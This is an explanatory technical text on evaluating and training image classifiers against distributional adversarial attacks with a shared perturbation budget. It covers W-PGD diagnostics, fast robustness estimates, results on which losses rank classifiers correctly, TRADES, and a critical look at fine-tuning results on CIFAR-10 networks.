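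Accuracy that rises with the radius always indicates a fault, because any dataset within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255. One possible cause is the step size. W-PGD sets it in proportion to the radius, so at a larger radius the same number of steps follows the curved loss less closely. The evaluator can replace the higher accuracy with the lower one from the smaller radius, which is still valid at the larger radius, but should also rerun the attack with more steps.

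Unused budget is a fault because an ideal attacker can always use the remainder on another image, as long as that image can still be misclassified. Using the full budget is much weaker evidence that the attack works well. If the code scales the perturbations to use exactly δ on every dataset, as the published W-PGD pseudocode does when taken literally, the attack will pass this check however badly it divides the budget among images.

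A breakdown of how the attack used its budget is more informative. At $p = 2$, the evaluator can add up the squared displacements separately for initial errors, new errors and images that stayed correct. With a rectified loss, the share for initial errors should be exactly zero. A positive share suggests a mistake in the code, such as comparing predictions with the network's original output instead of the true label. An ideal attack also uses no budget on images that stay correct, except for the one it may split. Moving each new error back to its boundary by bisection shows how much of the budget the attack used on overshooting.

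To test for convergence, the evaluator can run the attack for 50, 100 and 200 steps, reducing the step size in proportion. If accuracy falls by several points each time, the attack has not converged. If accuracy levels off, the attack has converged, but possibly on a poor division of the budget, since even a perfect maximiser of ReDLR can miss errors. Running a different attack, such as WDA, tests for this better than adding more steps.

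### Subsets and reordered batches

In a pointwise test, the result for one image doesn't depend on the other images, so an evaluator can attack a random subset and get an unbiased estimate of the accuracy on the full set. The example in RobustBench's installation guide loads 50 test images, which is enough for a quick check of a pointwise attack.

With a shared budget, the other images in the set affect how much budget each image gets. Splitting the earlier ten-image example into two sets of five, with a radius of 8 and an ideal attack, gives:

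| Set | Distances to error | Accuracy at p = ∞ | Accuracy at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0, 3, 7, 11, 18 | 40% | 11.3% |
| Second half | 0, 5, 9, 14, 25 | 60% | 19.4% |
| Average of the halves | | 50% | 15.4% |
| All ten together | | 50% | 15.1% |

The pointwise average matches the full result exactly. The distributional average is slightly higher. It can never be lower, because attacks that stay within δ on each half also stay within δ when combined. So evaluating on a subset makes a classifier look more robust on average, in addition to the usual sampling error. The difference should be small for a large random subset, but it could be considerable for a subset of 50 images or one with mostly easy or mostly hard images.

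The evaluation should also include images that the model already misclassifies, which pointwise work commonly leaves out. These images need no perturbation, so the attack can use their share of the budget on the others.

Reordering the images should change the result only by tiny rounding differences if the code shares one budget across the whole set, but it can change the result a lot if the code gives each batch its own budget. In the earlier example with distances of 2, 3, 10 and 11 and batches of two, accuracy was 25%. In the order 2, 11, 3, 10, the batches need 125 and 109 of their 128 units of squared budget, so accuracy falls to 0%. Running the attack on two random orders is a quick way to detect this fault, if the evaluator uses the same random starting point for each image in both runs.

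### Fast estimates from a single gradient

Bai and colleagues also propose two quick estimates of the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack. This share is $R_\delta = A_\delta / A$, where $A$ is the clean accuracy and $A_\delta$ is the adversarial accuracy.

The upper estimate is the accuracy after moving every image once according to the displacement formula. It is a valid upper bound as long as the moved dataset stays within the budget.

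The lower estimate uses the loss. Let $L_{\text{wrong}}$ be the mean clean loss on misclassified images, $L_{\text{right}}$ the mean on correct ones, and $V(\delta)$ the highest mean loss over the dataset within radius δ. Bai and colleagues argue that, at a small radius, turning a correct image into an error raises the total loss by at least about $L_{\text{wrong}} - L_{\text{right}}$. The fall in accuracy therefore can't be much larger than the rise in mean loss divided by this gap:

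$$A - A_\delta \;\leq\; \frac{V(\delta) - V(0)}{L_{\text{wrong}} - L_{\text{right}}} + o(\delta)$$

The clean loss is an average over both groups, $V(0) = A\,L_{\text{right}} + (1 - A)\,L_{\text{wrong}}$, so $A\,(L_{\text{wrong}} - L_{\text{right}}) = L_{\text{wrong}} - V(0)$. Dividing by $A$ and replacing $V(\delta)$ with its linear approximation $V(0) + \delta\Upsilon$ gives

$$R_\delta \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\delta\,\Upsilon}{L_{\text{wrong}} - V(0)} + o(\delta)$$

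ReDLR is zero on every misclassified image, so $L_{\text{wrong}} = 0$. It is negative on correct images, so $V(0)$ is negative and the denominator becomes $|V(0)|$. Without the error term, the lower estimate is

$$1 - \frac{\delta\,\Upsilon}{|V(0)|}$$

Suppose the mean clean loss is −0.6 and Υ is 0.03 per unit of 1/255. At a radius of 1/255, the estimate is 1 − 0.03/0.6 = 0.95, so a network with 90% clean accuracy would keep at least 85.5% accuracy under attack. The estimate reaches zero at 20/255. Bai and colleagues also compute a version that uses the mean loss after the one-step attack instead of $V(0) + \delta\Upsilon$, and report the smaller estimate.

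Both estimates are much faster than AutoAttack. For 100 images at a pointwise radius of 8/255, AutoAttack took 175 seconds on a ResNet-18 and 2,369 seconds on a WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network. The estimates took 0.49 and 1.46 seconds on the same two networks, respectively. At these rates, testing the larger network on all 10,000 images would take 66 hours with AutoAttack and about two and a half minutes with the estimates. The estimates are also about 50 times faster than a 50-step PGD attack.

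For pointwise attacks at 2/255 and 4/255, the measured share lies between the two estimates for all 61 networks. These measurements used 50-step PGD because AutoAttack would have taken too long. At 8/255, the lower estimate is above AutoAttack's result for some networks, so it is no longer a lower bound. The linear approximation underestimates cross-entropy at this radius, so the estimate of surviving accuracy is too high. Bai and colleagues suggest recomputing $V(\delta)$ with a five-step attack. If the estimate barely changes, the linear approximation is probably adequate. If it changes a lot, the evaluator should use the five-step value and perhaps try ten steps.

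At $p = 2$, they compare the estimates with W-PGD at 1/510 and 1/255. The lower estimate is below W-PGD's share on every network, by between 2 and 20 percentage points at 1/255. But W-PGD overestimates accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show that the estimate is below the true value. The pointwise figures again provide a stricter test. `Wang2020Improving` has a clean accuracy of 87.51%, which pointwise attacks lower to 82.15% at 2/255 and 75.47% at 4/255. At $p = 2$ and a radius of 1/255, the attacker has an average squared budget of 1 unit. Causing all the errors within 2/255 uses at most 0.21 of this. The remaining 0.79 is enough to cause errors on at least another 4.9% of the images within 4/255, so the true accuracy is at most 77.2%. The lower estimate corresponds to 82.0%, nearly 5 points above that.

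By the same calculation, the lower estimate fails on at least five of the 61 networks at 1/255, including `Sehwag2021Proxy_ResNest152`, which ranks second at $p = 2$. Failures are also expected in theory if distances to error are spread evenly near zero, because an ideal attacker at $p = 2$ then causes errors on a share of images proportional to $\delta^{2/3}$. For small $\delta$ this share exceeds any fixed multiple of $\delta$, so a linear estimate will be too optimistic. Bai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attacks rarely succeed at small radii, but on these networks pointwise accuracy already falls by 2 to 4 points per unit within the first 2/255.

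The estimates are still useful for choosing which networks to attack in full, but an evaluator shouldn't report the lower estimate as a guarantee. Bai and colleagues also use the lower estimate to bound accuracy on unseen data, by adding a limit on how far a sample of $N$ images is likely to be from the full population. This limit shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 3,072, so going from one training image to 50,000 reduces the limit by only about 0.4%.

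## Choosing other losses for ranking and training classifiers

An attack uses its loss to find errors, which the evaluator then counts. A loss that works well for this can put classifiers in the wrong order if they are ranked by the highest average loss an attacker can reach instead of by their error counts. It can also leave a network unable to learn from its errors during training, which adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss under attack.

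### Two classifiers in the wrong order

Suppose there are ten classes and every test image behaves the same way. Classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on the original image. The attacker can maximize A's cross-entropy within the radius by moving the image to a point where the true class has 0.49 and one other class has 0.51. Classifier B gives the true class 0.19 and each of the other nine classes 0.09, wherever the attacker moves the image.

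| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy before the attack | 0.01 | 1.66 |
| Highest cross-entropy under attack | 0.71 | 1.66 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 0% | 100% |

Classifier A has lower cross-entropy than classifier B both before and during the attack, although A misclassifies every attacked image and B misclassifies none. B's loss is high because it spreads its probability over ten classes, but this spread never changes its prediction.

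With only two classes, a classifier that is wrong on everything can't have a lower average cross-entropy than one that is always right, because every error has a loss of at least log 2 = 0.693 and every correct prediction has less. But a classifier with 95% error can. If its errors have a loss of 0.70 and the remaining 5% of the weight has a loss of 0.01, its average loss is 0.666. A classifier that always gives the true class a probability of 0.51 makes no errors but has a loss of 0.673.

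Le and colleagues prove that this can happen with many losses. For a classifier $f$, let $V_L(f)$ be the highest average of the loss $L$ over all datasets within Wasserstein distance δ of the original, and let $E(f)$ be the highest error rate over the same datasets. Their theorem requires that

$$\inf_{\text{correct}} L \;<\; \inf_{\text{wrong}} L \;\leq\; \sup_{\text{correct}} L$$

where "correct" and "wrong" refer to the sets of logits that give a right or a wrong prediction for some label. So the lowest losses must belong to correct predictions, but correct predictions must also have losses that reach or approach the lowest loss of a wrong one.

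If this condition holds, then for every radius δ > 0, every order $p$ from 1 to ∞ and every ζ between 0 and 1, there are a dataset and two classifiers $f$ and $g$ with

$$E(g) = 0, \qquad E(f) > 1 - \zeta, \qquad V_L(f) < V_L(g)$$

In words, a classifier with almost total error under attack can have a lower worst-case loss than one with no error at all. Le and colleagues check the condition for cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. ReDLR isn't among their examples, but it also meets the condition when there are at least three classes:

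| Loss | Range on correct predictions | Range on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $K$ classes | above 0, below log $K$ | above or equal to log 2 |
| Margin loss | below 0 | 0 or more |
| DLR | from −1 to just below 0 | 0 or more |
| ReDLR | from −1 to just below 0 | 0 |

For example, suppose the attacker can cause errors on 95% of the weight for one classifier, and ReDLR is −1 on the rest, so the worst-case loss is −0.05. A second classifier has logits of 0.04 for the true class, 0 for one wrong class and −0.96 for the others, wherever the attacker moves the image. It is never wrong, but its worst-case loss is −0.04, so it ranks below the first under ReDLR.

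The margin loss has a problem too, because it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying a classifier's logits by ten multiplies its worst-case margin loss by ten without changing any of its predictions, so two versions of the same classifier can get very different scores.

### The only losses that always rank correctly

Le and colleagues also prove which losses always give the right order. The requirement is that

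$$E(f) > E(g) \iff V_L(f) > V_L(g)$$

for every dataset, every positive radius and every pair of classifiers. This holds exactly when the loss has the form

$$L(y, z) = b_y + a \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction from } z \text{ is wrong}], \qquad a > 0$$

where $y$ is the true label, $z$ the logits and $b_y$ a constant for each label. Such a loss is the zero-one loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that may differ between cats and ships.

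A loss of this form works because the attacker can't change labels. The constants therefore add the same amount to every classifier's average, so $V_L(f)$ is that amount plus $a\,E(f)$.

The other direction is less obvious. Le and colleagues build a counterexample for each way in which a loss could depart from this form:

- The loss varies among correct predictions. Let it be 0.01 or 1.66 on correct predictions and 2.5 on an error. A classifier that is wrong on 60% of the images and confident on the rest averages 1.50, which beats a classifier that is always right but always unsure, at 1.66.
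- The loss varies among errors. A classifier that is wrong on 60% of the images with a loss of 0.71 each beats one that is wrong on 40% with a loss of 5 each.
- Errors add different amounts for different labels. If an error adds 1 for a cat and 3 for a ship, and the dataset is 60% cats, then misclassifying every cat adds 0.6 to the average and misclassifying every ship adds 1.2.

These examples work without an attack. To extend them to a positive radius, Le and colleagues place the images far apart and make each classifier's output constant around each image, so the attacker can change almost nothing. The result also holds for bounded inputs such as pixel values, because the requirement covers every radius and they can choose one that is small compared with the gaps between images.

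ReDLR is constant on errors but varies on correct predictions, so it does not have the required form. Removing the gradient from misclassified images improves an attack but doesn't make the resulting loss a fair score.

A loss can fail the requirement without allowing a near-total reversal. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy on correct predictions and 10 on every error. With ten classes, a classifier that is never wrong under attack has a worst-case loss of at most log 10 = 2.30. A classifier with error rate $E$ has a worst-case loss of at least $10E$, so it can rank ahead of the first only if $E$ is below 23%. Raising the constant lowers this limit and brings the score closer to a simple count of errors.

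### How much the theorems say about real networks

The theorems cover all measurable scoring functions, which include practically any rule for assigning logits to images. In the proof of the near-total reversal at finite $p$, the worse classifier is wrong at only one point in the input space, and trained networks don't behave like this. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee that ranking by loss is correct, but they don't show how often it fails for the networks people compare.

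Le and colleagues give two illustrations with trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compare a ResNet-18 with eight others using WDA, which collects candidate points for each image and then divides the budget among them. For each network, they divide the budget twice using the same candidates, once to maximise the error rate and once to maximise cross-entropy. On the full test set, one of the eight networks has both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at every order they plot.

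The ranking does reverse on ordinary data, but this result concerns the candidates, not the exact worst case. WDA searches for the nearest errors, where cross-entropy is often moderate. A search for the highest cross-entropy might find very different values, so it is unknown how the two networks would rank under the true worst-case cross-entropy.

The other illustration gives the extreme result, 100% error for one network and 0% for the other, but each comparison uses only one photograph. Le and colleagues selected the photographs so that one network misclassifies the unaltered image, while the other classifies that image and all its candidates correctly but has the higher cross-entropy. For both networks, the unaltered photograph has the highest cross-entropy among the candidates, so the attack leaves it unchanged. The example confirms that trained networks can produce the pattern in the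 theorem, but it isn't evidence about their performance on a test set.

A practical way to rank classifiers is to search for errors with a surrogate loss and then compare their adversarial accuracy. The measured accuracy still depends on the strength of the attack, but a perfect attack would give the right order.

### Why training needs a different loss from the attack

If cross-entropy can rank classifiers so badly, it may seem odd to train with it. Training can rely instead on the upper bound mentioned earlier, which also holds for the worst case:

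$$E(f) \leq \frac{V_{\text{CE}}(f)}{\log 2}$$

A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.1 would guarantee an error rate of at most 14%. For classifiers A and B above, the bound exceeds 100% and so doesn't limit their error rates, which is why their order could be wrong. The guarantee also requires the true worst-case loss, and an attack may find a lower one.

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker should use the margin loss and the defender should train with an upper bound such as cross-entropy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument.

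Robey and colleagues tested the pairing on a ResNet-18 in the pointwise setting. Under a 40-step PGD attack, ordinary PGD training reached 45.91% accuracy at its best checkpoint but fell to 39.45% by the end of training. The paired version, with the same number of attack steps, reached 45.22% at its best checkpoint and ended at 45.00%. The pairing largely prevented the late decline but did not raise the peak. Under APGD the advantage was smaller, since ordinary training declined by only 1.7 points.

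ReDLR is difficult to use for training because its gradient is zero on examples that the network clearly misclassifies. Adding 1 to ReDLR gives a loss that is between 0 and 1 on correct predictions and exactly 1 on errors. This loss is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, so a developer could in principle minimise it. But if the network misclassifies an attacked photograph of a cat by a clear margin, a small change to the weights leaves the photograph misclassified and ReDLR at 0, so the network learns nothing from it. As the attack gets stronger, more of the training set has no effect on the weights.

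Cross-entropy's gradient is largest on images the classifier misclassifies with high confidence. This wastes budget in a distributional attack, but it is useful in a weight update because those images most need correcting.

### TRADES

The usual way to combine accuracy on clean images with robustness is TRADES, a training method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under a pointwise attack into two parts:

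$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within δ of the decision boundary. In the ten-image example with a radius of 8, the natural error is 20% and the boundary error is 30%, from the images at distances 3, 5 and 7. The same split works with a shared budget if boundary error is redefined as the share of all images that the classifier gets right but the attacker can reach within the budget. At $p = 2$ that share is 64.9%, and adding the natural error gives the total error of 84.9%.

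Lowering either natural error or robust error can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the true label alternates between two classes along a line, in intervals as short as the attacker's radius. A classifier that follows the labels has no natural error but 100% robust error, while one that predicts the same class everywhere has 50% natural error and 50% robust error.

TRADES therefore has one term for each part and a weight β to balance them. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, write the version for several classes as

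$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \delta} \text{KL}\left(f(x), f(x')\right)\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the predicted probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the original. The second term doesn't use the true label and rewards the network for giving the same answer before and after the attack. The first term trains the network to make that answer correct.

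### Training against a shared budget

Bai and colleagues, in their 2025 work on training, replace the pointwise attack in TRADES with a distributional one at $p = 2$. One training step goes as follows:

1. Estimate Υ, the combined gradient norm of the whole training set, from a random tenth of its images.
2. Draw a batch of 512 images and use Υ to set the batch's radius.
3. Attack the batch with 20 steps of W-PGD, using ReDLR.
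4. Update the weights to lower $\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\text{CE}(f(x), f(x'))$, with β = 6.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attack changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The first term of the training loss is −log 0.9 = 0.11. The second term is −0.9 log 0.4 − 0.1 log 0.6 = 0.88, or 5.3 after multiplying by six. ReDLR has a value of 0 and no gradient on the attacked photograph, but the cross-entropy between the two predictions still pushes the network to predict "cat" again.

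The second term is worth checking in any implementation. The cross-entropy between two predictions equals their KL divergence plus the entropy of the first, which measures how unsure the network is on the clean image. If the attack leaves an already misclassified image unchanged, as ReDLR is meant to do, the KL divergence is zero and only the entropy remains. Minimizing the term then lowers the entropy, which makes the network more confident in its wrong answer.

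With two classes and a probability of 0.3 for the true class, the first term pushes the margin up with a gradient of magnitude 0.70, while six times the entropy pushes it down with 1.07, so the update would make the error worse. Using the KL divergence, or treating the clean prediction as a constant in the second term, avoids this.

### Setting the budget for each batch

A training batch can't directly share a budget with the rest of the dataset, because the weights change between batches. Bai and colleagues therefore use the batch radius described earlier, $\delta_B = \delta\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$. At $p = 2$, $\Upsilon_B$ is the root mean square of the gradient norms in the batch, and $\Upsilon$ is the same quantity for the whole training set.

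Take four images with gradient norms of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a radius of 8. The first has no gradient because it is already misclassified. The batches are the first two images and the last two:

| | First batch | Second batch | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared gradient norm | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Radius | 3.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Total squared budget | 18 | 238 | 256 |

The two budgets add up to the budget for the whole set. This holds in general because the average of $\Upsilon_B^2$ over equal batches is $\Upsilon^2$, so the average of $\delta_B^2$ is $\delta^2$.

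The rule also moves each image as far as the displacement formula would without batches. Within a batch, an image with gradient norm $g_i$ moves by $\delta_B\,g_i/\Upsilon_B$, which equals $\delta\,g_i/\Upsilon$. The images in the example move by 0, 4.3, 8.6 and 12.8 either way. The batched attack does worse than the unbatched one only in later steps, when the gradients have changed but the batch budgets have not. If a batch runs out of correctly classified images to attack, its remaining budget can't move to another batch.

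In training, Υ is estimated from a sample. If the estimate is 10% too low, every batch gets a radius 11% too large and the attacked dataset exceeds the limit. This matters little for training a network, but an evaluator who uses the rule should compute Υ from the full test set.

The estimate also takes time, since using a tenth of the 40,000 training images requires 4,000 extra gradients for each batch, compared with 10,240 for the attack itself. Bai and colleagues tried smoothing the estimate over successive batches, moving it only 10% of the way towards each new value. They report that using the newest estimate alone always worked better, but in their tables for four networks it gave the higher distributional accuracy in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was, however, part of the best configuration for every network.

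### Results on five networks

Bai and colleagues used the method to fine-tune networks that already resist pointwise attacks. They took five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and trained each for up to 20 epochs on 40,000 of the original training images, keeping 10,000 for validation. They either reset the last layer and trained only that layer, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network.

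The table shows accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, at a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm. The pointwise test is 20-step PGD with cross-entropy, and the distributional test is 20-step W-PGD with ReDLR at $p = 2$.

| Network | Clean | Pointwise | Distributional | Distributional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019 (TRADES) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 | +7.5 |
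| Chen and Lee 2024 | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 | +9.7 |
| Gowal 2020 | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 | +1.2 |
| Cui 2023 | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 | +4.9 |
| Wang 2023 | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 | +3.8 |

All five networks gain distributional accuracy and lose some clean accuracy. The two whose developers used only the original CIFAR-10 photographs gain the most distributional accuracy, and they also gain 2 to 3 points in the pointwise test. The other three lose 1.4 to 3.1 points in that test.

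Bai and colleagues describe the gains as weaker for networks trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. Of these five networks, only Cui's and Wang's used synthetic images, 20 million each, but the smallest gain is on the Gowal network, whose developers added real photographs from another collection. The gains are probably weaker in both cases because fine-tuning used a much smaller dataset than the original training did. Still, fine-tuning for 20 epochs on 40,000 photographs changed the result for Wang's network, which its developers had trained for 2,400 epochs.

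The outcome also depends heavily on the settings. The table gives the best of eight configurations for each network, apparently chosen by test accuracy, so the gains look somewhat larger than a developer should expect. Only one of the eight configurations improved the Gowal network's distributional accuracy. For the Cui network, resetting the last layer improved distributional accuracy at every setting, but retraining all the layers at the higher learning rate reduced it from 53.16% to about 19%. The TRADES network improved only when all its layers were trained.

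The experiments include no control in which the same networks receive 20 more epochs of ordinary pointwise TRADES. Two of the networks improved in both tests, so some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than the shared budget. Showing that ReDLR itself helps would also require an experiment with a different attack loss in step 3.

Bai and colleagues suggest training from scratch on a single objective that combines pointwise and distributional terms, which might avoid the pointwise losses. They leave this to future work because of the computation it requires.

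### Whether the gains would survive a stronger attack

The distributional test uses the same attack as the training, W-PGD with ReDLR. A network can become harder for this attack to fool without its images moving further from misclassification. For example, fine-tuning could change the relative sizes of the gradients so that W-PGD divides its budget less well. The measured accuracy would rise, but an attacker who divided the budget better would do as much damage as before.

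Results on the original networks show how much room there is for this. Le and colleagues attacked two of the five, before fine-tuning, with WDA's own search at the same radius and order:

| Network | 20-step W-PGD | WDA's own search | Gap | Reported gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui 2023 | 53.16% | 35.17% | 18.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Wang 2023 | 52.14% | 34.73% | 17.4 points | 3.8 points |

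The test overestimates the original networks' accuracy by several times the improvement it measures. The improvement could still be real if the overestimate is about the same before and after fine-tuning, but the results don't establish this. Le and colleagues did not attack the fine-tuned networks, and Bai and colleagues report no stronger distributional attack on them.

The pointwise figures have a similar weakness. Robey and colleagues list the original Wang network's accuracy as 67.31% under AutoAttack and 70.62% under the 20-step PGD test. That 3.3-point difference is larger than any pointwise gain in the experiment.

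Methods based on TRADES are especially worth checking because Li and colleagues found that TRADES sometimes produces networks that defeat gradient attacks without being robust, a fault known as gradient masking. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. One had 24.41% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% and 10.42%, so an evaluator using only PGD would have preferred it even though it was less robust to AutoAttack.

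They attribute the fault to the term that matches the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and Bai and colleagues keep this term in their weight update. However, Li and colleagues saw no such failures in ten runs with β = 6 and a batch size of 512, the values Bai and colleagues use. Those runs used pointwise attacks and trained the network from scratch, so they make masking less likely here but don't rule it out.

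The missing test is to run WDA before and after fine-tuning, which would show whether the distances to error had grown. This should be fairly quick, since WDA's search took 13 to 14 minutes on each of the original Cui and Wang networks. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would help to detect gradient masking. Without these tests, the experiment shows only that fine-tuning improves resistance to W-PGD, and the worst case may not improve by the same amount.
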